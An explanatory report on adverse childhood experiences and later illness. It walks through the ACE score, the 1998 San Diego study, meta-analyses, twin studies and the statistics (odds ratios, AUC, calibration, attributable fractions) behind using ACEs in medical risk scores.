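# Adverse childhood experiences as predictors of later health, and their use in AI risk scores

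## What adverse childhood experiences are and how a risk score works

Adverse childhood experiences (ACEs) are types of abuse, neglect or serious household trouble experienced before the age of 18. Much of the research goes back to a 1990s survey of patients at a San Diego clinic, in which adults who reported more kinds of childhood adversity also had more depression, addiction, and heart and lung disease. Hundreds of studies have followed. Childhood history therefore looks useful for predicting who will fall ill. Some clinicians now screen patients for ACEs, and researchers use ACEs as inputs to machine learning models that produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person is to have or develop a condition. Such a score applies to one person, whereas the original finding concerns averages over thousands of people.

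### The ten categories and the ACE score

The standard list has ten categories. The CDC, the US federal public health agency, groups them under abuse, neglect and household challenges. It ran the San Diego survey with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. The last column below gives the share of the survey's 17,337 participants who reported each category. The neglect figures cover only about half of the participants, because researchers added the neglect questions in the second of the survey's two waves.

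| Category | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional abuse | An adult at home swore at, insulted or belittled the child, or made the child fear physical harm | 10.6% |
| Physical abuse | An adult at home pushed, grabbed or slapped the child, or hit hard enough to leave marks | 28.3% |
| Sexual abuse | Someone at least five years older had, or attempted, sexual contact with the child | 20.7% |
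| Emotional neglect | The family rarely or never gave love, closeness or support | 14.8% |
| Physical neglect | Too little food, dirty clothes, or no one to protect the child or go with them to a doctor | 9.9% |
| Mother treated violently | A father, stepfather or boyfriend hit or threatened the child's mother or stepmother | 12.7% |
| Household substance abuse | Someone at home was a problem drinker or used street drugs | 26.9% |
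| Household mental illness | Someone at home was depressed or mentally ill, or attempted suicide | 19.4% |
| Parental separation or divorce | The parents separated or divorced at any point | 23.3% |
| Household member in prison | Someone at home went to prison | 4.7% |

A person's ACE score is the number of categories that apply to them, from 0 to 10. Among the participants, 36.1% scored 0, 26.0% scored 1, and 12.5% scored 4 or more. A score of 4 or more is often treated as "high". *Recommendations for Population-Based Applications of the Adverse Childhood Experiences Study* (Sherin, Stillerman and colleagues, 2022), a position statement for the American College of Preventive Medicine, describes 4 as a common cut point for intervention.

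Suppose Anna, a 45-year-old woman, fills in the University at Buffalo's *Finding Your ACE Score*, a form with ten yes/no questions. Her father drank heavily throughout her childhood, which is one point. He insulted her most days, which is a second. Her mother was depressed and once attempted suicide, but both count as household mental illness, so together they add one point, her third. Her parents divorced when she was twelve, which is a fourth. Her father also slapped her twice, without leaving a mark. The question on slapping includes the words "often or very often", so Anna answers no, and her ACE score is 4.

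Now imagine Ben, whose uncle sexually abused him for six years and whose childhood was otherwise safe. Ben's ACE score is 1.

The score counts kinds of adversity, regardless of how bad each one was, how long it lasted or how old the child was. *Beyond Household Adversities*, which relies on the score, lists this equal weighting of unlike experiences among its limitations. The score also leaves out good experiences. If a child spent every weekend with a grandmother who adored her, no question on the form would record it. For this reason, the Harvard Center on the Developing Child's *Take the ACEs Quiz* warns that the quiz can give insight into who might be at risk, but not into who is.

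### The 1998 study

Felitti, Anda and colleagues published the survey's first results in 1998, in *Relationship of Childhood Abuse and Household Dysfunction*. They began by objecting that most earlier research had looked at one type of abuse at a time, particularly sexual abuse. Drinking, violence and abuse tend to occur in the same homes, so researchers who studied only one of them could attribute to it harm that the others had caused.

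The study took place at Kaiser's Health Appraisal Clinic in San Diego, where more than 45,000 adults a year had a standard medical examination. The researchers included everyone who completed the examination between August 1995 and March 1996, except in December, when people are less likely to answer surveys. They mailed a questionnaire to each of these 13,494 people within about a week of the visit. The patients' medical histories were already on file, so the questions about childhood could not influence those answers. After a second mailing, 9,508 people (70.5%) had replied. The researchers then excluded respondents with incomplete answers, the largest group being 753 people who had left out information on sexual abuse. That left 8,056 people for the analysis, or 59.7% of the original sample. Their average age was 56, 79% were white and 43% had finished college.

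The questionnaire had 17 questions on childhood, in seven categories: psychological abuse, physical abuse, sexual abuse, violence against the mother, and living with someone who abused alcohol or drugs, with someone who was mentally ill or suicidal, or with someone who went to prison. A "yes" to any question in a category counted as exposure to it, and a person's score was the number of categories they were exposed to, from 0 to 7. In the sample, 52% had at least one exposure and 6.2% had four or more. Exposures tended to occur together. Depending on the category, 65% to 93% of the people exposed to it were also exposed to at least one other.

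For each health problem, the team then compared people at each score with people at 0, using a statistical method called logistic regression to adjust for age, sex, race and education. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The table below shows some of the results for people with four or more exposures compared with people with none. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the range of values that are plausible given the data.

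| Outcome | No exposures | Four or more | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever attempted suicide | 1.2% | 18.3% | 12.2 (8.5–17.5) |
| Ever injected drugs | 0.3% | 3.4% | 10.3 (4.9–21.4) |
| Considers self an alcoholic | 2.9% | 16.1% | 7.4 (5.4–10.2) |
| Two or more weeks of depressed mood in past year | 14.2% | 50.7% | 4.6 (3.8–5.6) |
| Chronic bronchitis or emphysema | 2.8% | 8.7% | 3.9 (2.6–5.8) |
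| Ischaemic heart disease | 3.7% | 5.6% | 2.2 (1.3–3.7) |
| Diabetes | 4.3% | 5.8% | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) |

The share of people who had attempted suicide rose with each higher exposure category, from 1.2% among those with no exposures to 2.4%, 4.3%, 9.5% and finally 18.3%. Diabetes was slightly less common among people with one or two exposures than among people with none, and the confidence interval for its odds ratio has a lower bound of 1.0. In their abstract, Felitti and colleagues report a graded relationship for every disease they studied, but their results show no statistically significant one for diabetes or stroke.

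The childhood data came from adults' memories, which can be unreliable, and the researchers wrote that such data could only demonstrate associations rather than cause. They also suspected that for some outcomes the intensity of adversity, or a particular combination of experiences, might matter more than the number of experiences. They thought their figures were, if anything, too low, because adults with documented histories of abuse often fail to report it, and some of the people with the most exposures may have died too young to attend the clinic.

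The 1998 study had seven categories, though later writers, including Sherin and colleagues, often say it had ten. Dong, Anda and colleagues (2004) explain in *The interrelatedness of multiple forms of childhood abuse, neglect, and household dysfunction* that subsequent papers from the same survey used eight, adding parental separation or divorce, and that the second wave, in 1997, added emotional and physical neglect. The cut-offs also changed. In the 1998 study, a beating that left marks counted if it happened "often or very often". For Dong and colleagues "sometimes" was enough, and the share of people with physical abuse rose from 10.8% to 26.4%. Most of that rise presumably comes from the cut-off, since both waves drew on the same clinic.

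Changes like these can alter a person's score. Anna scores 4 on the ten-category list but 3 on the 1998 list, which did not include divorce. According to the review *Defining and distinguishing early life stress, trauma, adversity, toxic and chronic stress*, there is still no consensus on exactly how to measure ACEs, and researchers regularly modify the original scale to fit their samples.

### From features to a decision

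A risk score is calculated from features, the input variables of a model. Anna's features might be her age, her sex and her ACE score. The model combines them into a probability, and a probability above a set threshold leads to an action, such as a referral.

Logistic regression, the method of the 1998 study, is also one of the simplest ways to do the combining. Each feature x gets a weight b, and the model adds up the weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds:

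ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted probability and a is the value of the sum when all features are zero. An invented model of depression might use the ACE score as its only feature, with a = −3 and b = 0.5. For Anna the sum is −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1, which gives odds of about 0.37 and a probability of 27%. For someone with a score of 0, the probability is 4.7%. If Anna had filled in the 1998 questionnaire instead, her score would have been 3 and her probability 18%. If the clinic offers an assessment to everyone above 20%, Anna gets one only if the form includes a question about divorce.

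Each extra category in this model multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The weight in the model is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio that an epidemiology paper would report. More flexible machine learning models replace the weighted sum with a more complicated function, but they still use features to calculate a probability.

The choice of threshold depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A common threshold for choosing the more extensive operation is 10%, which means accepting up to nine such operations on women with benign tumours for every one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from different countries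 gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, depending on how they weighed a missed cancer against needless surgery. Felitti and colleagues did not weigh harms in this way for four ACEs. They used "four or more" as the highest category in each comparison to pool the few people with high scores.

### Measuring how good a score is

Imagine 100 people, 20 of whom develop depression. A clinic has flagged everyone with an ACE score of 4 or more.

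| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that has the outcome, here 20%. Half of the flagged people and one in six of the others develop depression, so the *relative risk*, the first probability divided by the second, is 3. The odds of depression are 5 to 5 in the flagged group and 15 to 75 in the rest, or 1 and 0.2, so the *odds ratio* is 5. The two measures are close only when the outcome is rare, and they are easily confused. The "4- to 12-fold increased health risks" in the abstract of the 1998 paper are odds ratios. Depressed mood was about 3.6 times as common among people with four or more exposures as among those with none, while the odds ratio was 4.6.

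*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags, here 5 of 20, or 25%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule leaves unflagged, here 75 of 80, or 94%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that both are calculated within groups defined by the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which here is 5 of 10, or 50%.

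All three of those figures change with the threshold. The *AUC* (area under the curve) covers every threshold. It is the probability that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented group contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and the flag acts as a score with two levels. In 375 pairs only the person with depression is flagged, in 75 only the other person is, and the remaining 1,150 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (375 + 575) / 1,600, or 0.59. Despite an odds ratio of 5, this rule ranks people only slightly better than chance. In *Poor Individual Risk Classification From Adverse Childhood Experiences Screening*, Meehan, Baldwin and colleagues (2022) returned to the original survey and found AUCs for the full ACE score from 0.50 to 0.76, depending on the outcome.

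*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If a model gives each of the ten flagged people a 50% chance of depression and five of them develop it, the model is well calibrated for that group. If it gives each of them a 90% chance, it is badly calibrated, but its AUC is the same because the order of the people has not changed. ADNEX's developers built it on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019. The AUC was high, at 0.91, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than the model had predicted. The later study was an *external validation*, which tests a finished model on people from another place, time or study. A test on more of the original patients might well have missed this underestimate.

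### Describing, explaining and predicting

An epidemiologist and the builder of a risk score can use the same equation, and even the same data, for different purposes. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) divides the scientific uses of data into description, prediction and "counterfactual prediction". Causal claims need the last of these, which means working out what would have happened if the world had been different.

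Among patients with four or more exposures, 18.3% had attempted suicide. That figure describes the group, whatever the reason for it. The claim that fewer of them would have attempted suicide after a safer childhood is causal, and it requires an argument that no third factor, such as poverty or an inherited tendency to depression, contributed to both the adversity and the attempts. The figure is also a poor basis for predicting that a particular woman in the group has attempted suicide, since more than four in five of the group had not.

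Robert Anda, second author of the 1998 paper, has objected to inferring the last kind of statement from the first. In *Inside the Adverse Childhood Experience Score*, Anda, Porter and Brown (2020) call the score a relatively crude measure and criticize treatment algorithms that assign population averages to individual patients. They write that the score is "neither a diagnostic tool nor is it predictive at the individual level", a passage quoted by Sherin and colleagues.

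Sosa and Betancourt (2026) argue in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that success at one of these tasks does not establish success at another. A prescription for antidepressants is an excellent predictor of depression but does not cause it. Abuse can do lasting harm and still be a weak predictor of which abused children will be ill at fifty. Sosa and Betancourt treat decisions as a separate task, because even a well-calibrated probability does not settle what to do until someone has specified the costs and the available treatments. They give the example of an AI system that selects the patients with the highest predicted risk for a treatment, when other patients may benefit more.

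## How strongly childhood adversity is associated with later illness

The 1998 results came from one clinic in one city. *The effect of multiple adverse childhood experiences on health* (Hughes, Bellis and colleagues, 2017) combined them with later surveys in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of earlier studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It included 37 articles, covering 253,719 people, that compared adults with four or more ACEs to adults with none. It excluded studies of prisoners, homeless people and clinical groups, because few people in these groups have a low ACE score to compare with.

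The odds ratio was above 1 for all 23 outcomes examined. The table shows 13 of these outcomes. Its last column gives I², the share of the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, four or more ACEs against none | I² |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inactivity | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) | 65% |
| Overweight or obesity | 1.39 (1.13–1.71) | 75% |
| Diabetes | 1.52 (1.23–1.89) | 48% |
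| Cardiovascular disease | 2.07 (1.66–2.59) | 24% |
| Cancer | 2.31 (1.82–2.95) | 0% |
| Smoking | 2.82 (2.38–3.34) | 87% |
| Respiratory disease | 3.05 (2.47–3.77) | 0% |
| Anxiety | 3.70 (2.62–5.22) | 82% |
| Depression | 4.40 (3.54–5.46) | 80% |
| Problematic alcohol use | 5.84 (3.99–8.56) | 80% |
| Being a victim of violence | 7.51 (5.60–10.08) | 59% |
| Problematic drug use | 10.22 (7.62–13.71) | 12% |
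| Suicide attempt | 30.14 (14.73–61.67) | 77% |

The associations fall in much the same order as in San Diego, weak for weight and diabetes and very strong for drugs, violence and suicide. The odds ratio of 30 for suicide attempts is the least reliable. Five of its seven samples were students aged 18 to 25, all from one multi-country article. Without them the odds ratio is 12.5, close to the 12.2 found in San Diego in 1998, but one of the two remaining samples is the San Diego survey itself.

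All 37 articles relied on adults' recollections of childhood, including the 11 that used cohort studies, which follow people over time. Someone who is depressed may remember childhood as worse than it was, which would inflate the odds ratio. Surveys of the general population bias the ratio downward because they miss people who are homeless, in institutions or already dead. Hughes and colleagues point out that ACEs make all three more likely.

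### Adversity measured in childhood

Studies can avoid relying on adults' memories by recording adversity during childhood and following the participants into adulthood. *Prospective Longitudinal Associations Between Adverse Childhood Experiences and Adult Mental Health Outcomes* (Thurston, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only studies of this kind. It found 62, of which 39 reported figures that could be pooled. The pooled odds ratios are far lower than those from studies that rely on recall.

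| Adult outcome | Studies pooled | Odds ratio | After trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4 | 2.26 (1.75–2.77) | 1.87 |
| Anxiety | 14 | 1.78 (1.45–2.11) | 1.46 |
| Depression | 28 | 1.61 (1.45–1.76) | 1.46 |
| Psychotic-like experiences | 5 | 1.34 (1.13–1.54) | 1.28 |
| Suicidality | 7 | 1.28 (1.13–1.43) | 1.17 |

Trim-and-fill corrects for publication bias, the tendency of small studies with unimpressive results to stay unpublished. It estimates which results are missing and fills them in. Thurston and colleagues urge caution about the corrected figures for anxiety, depression and suicidality because the method ignores that many of the estimates came from the same studies.

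The odds ratios of 4.40 and 1.61 for depression compare different groups, so the difference between them cannot simply be attributed to memory. The 4.40 compares people at the top of the scale with people at the bottom. The 1.61 is an average of whatever contrasts the original studies reported, many of which concerned a single type of adversity, such as children who were bullied against children who were not. Some of the children who were not bullied will have had other adversities. If each type of adversity multiplied the odds of depression by 1.45, four types would multiply them by 1.45⁴, or 4.4. An odds ratio of about 1.6 for one type and one of 4.4 for four or more could therefore describe the same population.

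That calculation somewhat overstates the prospective associations, because the figures are unadjusted. The odds ratio for bullying already includes part of the effect of any abuse that the bullied children also suffered, so multiplying the odds ratios counts that part twice. For suicide, the calculation does not close the gap, since 1.28⁴ is only 2.7. The outcomes also differ, because most surveys of adults ask about suicide attempts over a lifetime, whereas Thurston and colleagues excluded lifetime measures on the grounds that the problem might have started and ended in childhood.

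The prospective review used unadjusted figures because the original studies had adjusted for such different things that their adjusted figures were not comparable. Hughes and colleagues had pooled a mixture of adjusted and unadjusted results. Adjustment usually lowers an odds ratio, so this difference cannot explain why the prospective figures are lower. The averaging method might explain some of the gap. Researchers normally average the logarithms of odds ratios, but the confidence intervals in the prospective review are symmetric, which suggests that it averaged the odds ratios themselves. On that scale, large odds ratios have large standard errors and so receive less weight, which would lower the average.

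Recording adversity early does not establish whether the adversity or the illness came first. In 76% of the prospective studies, researchers did not control for whether the child already had the mental health problem being studied. An anxious child may attract bullies and grow into an anxious adult, and these studies would count that as bullying followed by anxiety.

Thurston and colleagues had also planned to test whether risk rises with the number of adversities, but the studies did not share a common count. Some reported each type separately, others split children into exposed and unexposed, and others set their own thresholds, such as two or more episodes of confirmed maltreatment. The team therefore could not pool results by number of adversities, so their review has no prospective equivalent of the comparison between four or more ACEs and none.

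### Physical illness

In *Adverse childhood experiences and risk of non-mental medical diseases in adulthood*, Valiente-Gómez, Bücker and colleagues (2026) took the 250 studies covered by 36 meta-analyses, with about six million participants, and pooled their results again. The odds ratio for any ACE and any physical disease was 1.57 (1.49–1.66). It was 1.91 for headache, 1.79 for irritable bowel syndrome, 1.67 for diabetes and 1.46 for cardiovascular disease. If 10% of people without ACEs had a disease, an odds ratio of 1.57 would mean that about 15% of people with ACEs had it.

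Valiente-Gómez and colleagues graded each association on a four-step scale. "Convincing" evidence, the top grade, requires all of the following:

- more than 1,000 people with the disease
- a p-value below one in a million
- an I² below 50%
- a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, that excludes an odds ratio of 1
- no sign that small studies report larger effects or that there are more significant results than one would expect

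The next grade, "highly suggestive", requires only the first two conditions and a statistically significant result in the largest study. The overall figure of 1.57 has this grade. The two lower grades, "suggestive" and "weak", have looser requirements.

The grade measures how statistically solid an association is, not its size or whether it is causal. The association between bullying and any physical disease has an odds ratio of 2.04 but is graded only "highly suggestive". The association between ACEs and circulatory disease is graded "convincing" with an odds ratio of 1.19 (1.12–1.26), which would raise a 10% risk to 11.7%. That result comes from studies that followed people forward to see who became ill but relied on their memories for the ACEs. When both adversity and disease were measured prospectively, the association with hormonal, nutritional and metabolic disorders, a group that includes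 diabetes and obesity, was "convincing" with an odds ratio of 1.62 (1.42–1.85).

Pooled results like these mix studies that counted different adversities and adjusted for different things, so it is hard to say whether adversity is more closely tied to one disease than to another. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health at Age 50 Years* (Timmins, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing eleven health problems within one group of people. The data come from a British study that has followed about 17,000 people born in a single week of 1958. Interviewers collected information on adversity when the children were 7, 11 and 16, and asked further questions about childhood at 23, 33 and 44. The researchers identified 14 types of adversity, including some that are not on the standard list, such as the death of a parent or being kept off school to help at home. They weighted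 the data so that exposed and unexposed people were similar in five respects at birth, including birthweight and overcrowding in the home.

The table shows risk differences between people with four or more adversities and the rest. A risk difference is one group's percentage minus the other's, so it is given in percentage points.

| Problem at age 50 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Poor mental health | 8.4 (4.6 to 12.1) | 11.4 (7.6 to 15.1) |
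| Severe pain | 6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) | 7.2 (4.2 to 10.2) |
| Stomach or bowel problems | 5.7 (2.6 to 8.8) | 8.3 (5.3 to 11.3) |
| High blood pressure | 2.8 (−1.2 to 6.9) | 5.7 (2.4 to 8.9) |
| Migraine | 1.4 (−1.5 to 4.2) | 1.4 (−1.5 to 4.3) |
| Hay fever | −4.3 (−7.4 to −1.2) | 2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |

Skin and eyesight problems showed no clear excess either. This is evidence against the idea that people who remember unhappy childhoods just report more of every health problem, because they should then have reported more migraine and worse eyesight too. Timmins and colleagues make a similar argument against confounding, the possibility that a third factor produced the associations. That argument is weaker, since poverty could well affect pain more than it affects hay fever.

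Nearly half of the cohort's surviving members did not answer the question about pain, and the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. The information on abuse came entirely from memory, and the adversities with the largest risk differences were measured at least partly through recall.

### What "dose-response" means

Researchers often describe the link between ACEs and illness as a dose-response relationship, a term from pharmacology, where a larger dose of a drug has a larger effect. In *Cumulative exposure to childhood adversity and risk of adult psychosis*, Flinn, Hefferman-Clarke and colleagues (2025) applied the term to psychosis, which includes hallucinations and delusions. Their dose was the number of distinct traumatic experiences, counted much like an ACE score. In 20 studies with 59,975 people, the odds ratio for psychosis rose from 1.76 (1.39–2.22) for one experience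 to 6.46 (4.37–9.53) for five or more.

Flinn and colleagues interpret this as a risk that accelerates at higher doses, but whether it does depends on the scale. The odds ratio appears to accelerate when the increases are added, since the first experience adds 0.76 and the next four add nearly 1.2 each on average. In proportional terms, however, the increases get smaller after the first experience, which raises the odds by 76%, compared with about 38% for each later one. If every experience had multiplied the odds by 1.76, the odds ratio for five would have been about 17. This matters for a risk score built like the invented depression model, in which every extra point multiplies the odds by the same 1.65.

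None of the 20 studies was longitudinal. The researchers also removed one large study, a 2005 paper on hallucinations that Felitti and Anda co-wrote, from the main analysis because it lowered the overall result too much. Its scale went up to seven experiences, more than the others, and its large sample dominated the average. There are statistical grounds for leaving it out, but the odds ratio of 6.46 therefore excludes one of the larger studies, which found a weaker association.

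The risk of later illness rises with the number of kinds of childhood adversity, which is some evidence that adversity causes illness. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed such a gradient in 1965 among the signs that an association may be causal. Chance or an anomaly in one category would be unlikely to produce a steady rise over four or five levels in study after study. But poverty could also produce one, if the poorest families have both the most kinds of adversity and the worst health.

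A count also cannot show that the number of adversities itself matters. Suppose that sexual abuse were the only adversity that raised the risk of a certain illness, from 10% to 30%. Suppose too that 5% of people with one adversity had been sexually abused, compared with 60% of people with five. The illness would then affect 11% of people with one adversity and 22% of people with five. These figures would show a dose-response relationship even though only sexual abuse had any effect.

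The types do seem to differ. In the prospective review, the odds ratio for adult depression was 1.31 for parental separation and about 1.75 for abuse and neglect. In the 1958 cohort, abuse, neglect and family conflict were associated with the widest range of health problems. Ben, whose uncle abused him for six years, has a dose of 1 on the psychosis curve, while Anna has a dose of 4. The curve shows that people with four kinds of adversity are on average at higher risk than people with one kind, but it cannot show that Anna is at higher risk than Ben.

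### How far the results travel

For depression, I² was 80% in the retrospective review and 90% in the prospective one, so the studies' results vary by much more than chance would explain. The average odds ratio in the prospective review was 1.61, and the confidence interval of 1.45 to 1.76 describes the uncertainty about that average. The prediction interval, which describes the likely range for a new study, runs from 0.84 to 2.37. A new study in a new place could therefore find that adversity more than doubles the odds of depression, or it could find no association. Anyone who plans to use a risk score in a new clinic faces the same uncertainty.

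Studies disagree partly because they define outcomes differently. Hughes and colleagues found higher odds ratios for obesity in studies that set a higher threshold for body-mass index, and lower odds ratios for anxiety in studies that asked only about recent anxiety. Much of the disagreement remains unexplained. They tested eight possible reasons why the results for depression varied, such as sample size, national income and the number of ACEs measured, and none made a significant difference.

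Nearly all the evidence comes from rich countries. Of the 37 articles in the retrospective review, 21 used American samples and 7 British ones, and none covered a low-income country. In the prospective review, 59 of 62 studies came from high-income countries and the other three from upper-middle-income ones. Data from poorer countries are scarce partly because some cohort studies there, such as one that began following 5,000 ten-year-olds in the Philippines in 2016, have not yet produced data on adults. Little is known about how well ACEs predict illness where violence and hunger are widespread throughout life.

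### How common adversity is

ACEs are so common that having one is not unusual. In 2023 the CDC asked a nationally representative sample of American high school students about eight types of ACE. Swedo, Pampati and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health Conditions and Risk Behaviors*, report that 76.1% of those under 18 had experienced at least one and 18.5% had experienced four or more. Emotional abuse was by far the most common type, at 61.5%.

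That last figure depends heavily on which answers count as emotional abuse. Students reported how often a parent or other adult at home had insulted them or put them down, and the researchers counted every answer except "never", including "rarely". *Beyond Household Adversities* quotes the same question from the same series of surveys but gives a prevalence of 34.4%. The two sources nearly agree on physical abuse, at 31.8% and 32.1%, so the gap for emotional abuse presumably comes from a stricter cut-off in the second source.

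For adults, the main official source is the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone health survey in which states can include questions on ACEs. Using data from 2011 to 2020, Swedo, Aslam and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Adverse Childhood Experiences Among U.S. Adults*, estimated that 63.9% of adults had at least one ACE and 17.3% had four or more. The share with four or more ranged from 11.9% in New Jersey to 22.7% in Oregon, and was 25.2% among people aged 25 to 34 but 7.7% among those aged 65 and over. Older people may have forgotten more or be less willing to tell an interviewer. Childhoods may also have changed, and people with many ACEs may have died earlier. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. The analysis also left out almost 80,000 people who had skipped some questions, and those people reported more adversity on the questions they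 did answer.

The prevalence of adverse childhood experiences also changes over time. According to Child Trends' *Several Adverse Childhood Experiences Declined Modestly From 2018 to 2023* (2026), parental divorce and parental imprisonment became less common among American children over that period. The share whose families had struggled to afford basics such as food and housing fell from 15.5% in 2018 to 11.8% in 2021, during the pandemic, and then rose again.

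### The share of illness attributed to adversity

When an exposure is this common, even a modest relative risk can correspond to a great deal of illness. Epidemiologists express this as the population attributable fraction (PAF), the share of all cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed. If p is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk, then

PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

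If the risk among unexposed people is r₀, the risk in the whole population is r₀(1 + p(RR − 1)), where p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. Subtracting r₀ gives the excess risk, and dividing the excess by the population's risk gives the population attributable fraction (PAF).

In the 1958 cohort, 67.7% of men had at least one of the 14 adversities. Their estimated risk of severe pain at 50 was 8.70%, compared with 4.88% for men with none, a relative risk of 1.78. The population attributable fraction (PAF) is therefore 0.53 / 1.53, or 35%. Timmins and colleagues put the fraction at about a third for both severe pain and poor mental health. That is a little high, because the same calculation with their published risks gives 25% for severe pain in women and 26% to 28% for poor mental health. Even for severe pain in men, more than nine in ten of those with at least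 one adversity did not have the condition.

The CDC's figures for high school students are much higher. Swedo and colleagues attribute 89.4% of suicide attempts in the past year to ACEs. Compared with students who had no ACEs, attempts were 2.2 times as common among students with one, 5.2 times with two or three, and 12.4 times with four or more. The published prevalences (p) and ratios (RR), with p(RR − 1) summed over the three levels of exposure, give a population attributable fraction of 79%. The 89.4% therefore looks too high, though 79% would still be very large.

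Calculating a PAF requires assuming that the relative risk is entirely causal, so that without the adversity, exposed people would have had the same risk as unexposed people. Swedo and colleagues describe their fractions as the reduction expected from eliminating ACEs, yet they warn that the associations "should not be interpreted as causal". The students reported their adversities and their suicide attempts on the same day, and the survey could not account for social conditions that contribute to both.

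*Multiple trajectories of family adversity and poverty and adolescent self-harm* uses data from the Millennium Cohort, a study of British children, and includes persistent poverty alongside domestic violence, parental drinking and parents' poor mental health. Assuming the associations are causal, these adversities together account for 36.9% of suicide attempts and 13.2% of self-harm. Persistent poverty on its own was the largest single contributor to suicide attempts, at 17.3%. Poverty is not one of the ten standard ACEs, so a study that counts only those ten may attribute some of poverty's effects to them.

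## How much of the association is cause and effect

Suppose that Anna, whose father drank and whose mother was depressed, becomes depressed herself. These experiences may have caused her depression. If her family was poor, poverty could have contributed to both her father's drinking and her depression. Her mother may have passed on genes that raise the risk of depression, in which case Anna might have become depressed even in a calm home. Or Anna may have been a difficult child, and some of the adversity may have followed because her parents coped badly. All four explanations could be partly true for Anna, and all four could contribute to an odds ratio calculated from thousands of people.

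Social disadvantage is the easiest of these to check because researchers can measure it. *Childhood household dysfunction and psychiatric, criminal, and social outcomes in emerging adulthood* (Pitkänen, Sariaslan and colleagues, 2025) used official records on 835,987 people born in Finland between 1987 and 2000. Children of imprisoned parents were later arrested for violent crime at 4.5 times the rate of other children. After the researchers adjusted for facts recorded at birth, such as the parents' education and the mother's age, the figure was 2.5. These figures are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which new cases appear over time. Such adjustments can only account for what the records contain, and these records contained nothing about genes.

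The effects of genetic risk are hard to separate from those of the home because parents provide both, which geneticists call passive gene-environment correlation. A child's inherited traits can also draw out harsh treatment, which is called evocative correlation. Baldwin, Sallis and colleagues (2022), in *A genetically informed Registered Report on adverse childhood experiences and mental health*, cite adoption studies in which children with a genetic risk of behaviour problems received more negative parenting from their adoptive parents, who had not passed on those genes. They add that the child is not to blame, since parents are responsible for how they respond.

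There is also more direct evidence that the child's problems can come first. *Spillover mechanisms linking intimate partner violence and child maltreatment* describes a study of 237 families in which teacher-reported behaviour problems at age three predicted more physical discipline at five and a half. Physical illness may also precede maltreatment. According to the review *Child maltreatment and pediatric asthma*, roughly 30% to 50% of children in families under investigation for maltreatment have a chronic health condition, and several studies have found that such conditions raise the risk of maltreatment.

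### Comparing twins

Identical twins have the same genes and normally grow up in the same home at the same time. If the twin who suffered more adversity is also the one who becomes ill, inherited risk and family income cannot explain the difference. Fraternal twins share the home but only about half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing them removes less of the confounding.

*Adverse Childhood Experiences and Adult Mental Health Outcomes* (Daníelsdóttir, Aspelund and colleagues, 2024) reports both comparisons among 25,252 Swedish twins. The twins answered questions about seven types of adversity before age 19, and hospital records supplied their psychiatric diagnoses after that age. Of those who reported no adversity, 6.4% had a diagnosis, compared with 24.6% of those who reported three or more types. The table shows the odds ratios for any psychiatric disorder.

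| Comparison | Each additional ACE | Three or more ACEs against none |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample, ignoring pairs | 1.52 (1.48–1.57) | 4.57 (4.05–5.15) |
| Within fraternal pairs | 1.29 (1.14–1.47) | 2.25 (1.41–3.61) |
| Within identical pairs | 1.20 (1.02–1.40) | 2.11 (1.13–3.94) |

On the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses, the association per ACE is 39% smaller within fraternal pairs and 57.5% smaller within identical pairs. The estimate in the last row is based on few people, as only 97 identical twins in the comparison had three or more ACEs, and 17 of them had a diagnosis. For exactly two ACEs the odds ratio was 0.84 (0.50–1.42), so the odds do not rise steadily with the number of ACEs within identical pairs as they do in the whole sample. Of the individual types, sexual abuse had the most persistent association, with an odds ratio of 3.09 in the whole sample and 1.80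 (1.04–3.11) within identical pairs.

Daníelsdóttir and colleagues attribute the drop to genes and family background, but some of it probably comes from errors in the answers. Twins have similar childhoods, so a comparison within pairs discards much of the real variation in adversity and keeps all the random mistakes. Let λ be the reliability of the ACE score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences, and let r be the correlation between the scores of two twins. If there were no confounding at all, and the twins' mistakes were unrelated, the fraction of the ordinary association left within pairs would be roughly

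(λ − r) / (λ(1 − r))

The Swedish results imply that r is about 0.57 for identical twins. With a reliability of 0.8, mistakes alone would shrink the association by a third. With a reliability of 0.7, they would shrink it by 56%, almost the whole observed drop. A reliability of 0.7 is plausible, since earlier tests of the individual questions found only moderate agreement when people answered them twice. For fraternal twins, whose r is about 0.39, the same reliability gives a drop of 28%, less than the 39% observed. Some family confounding therefore seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

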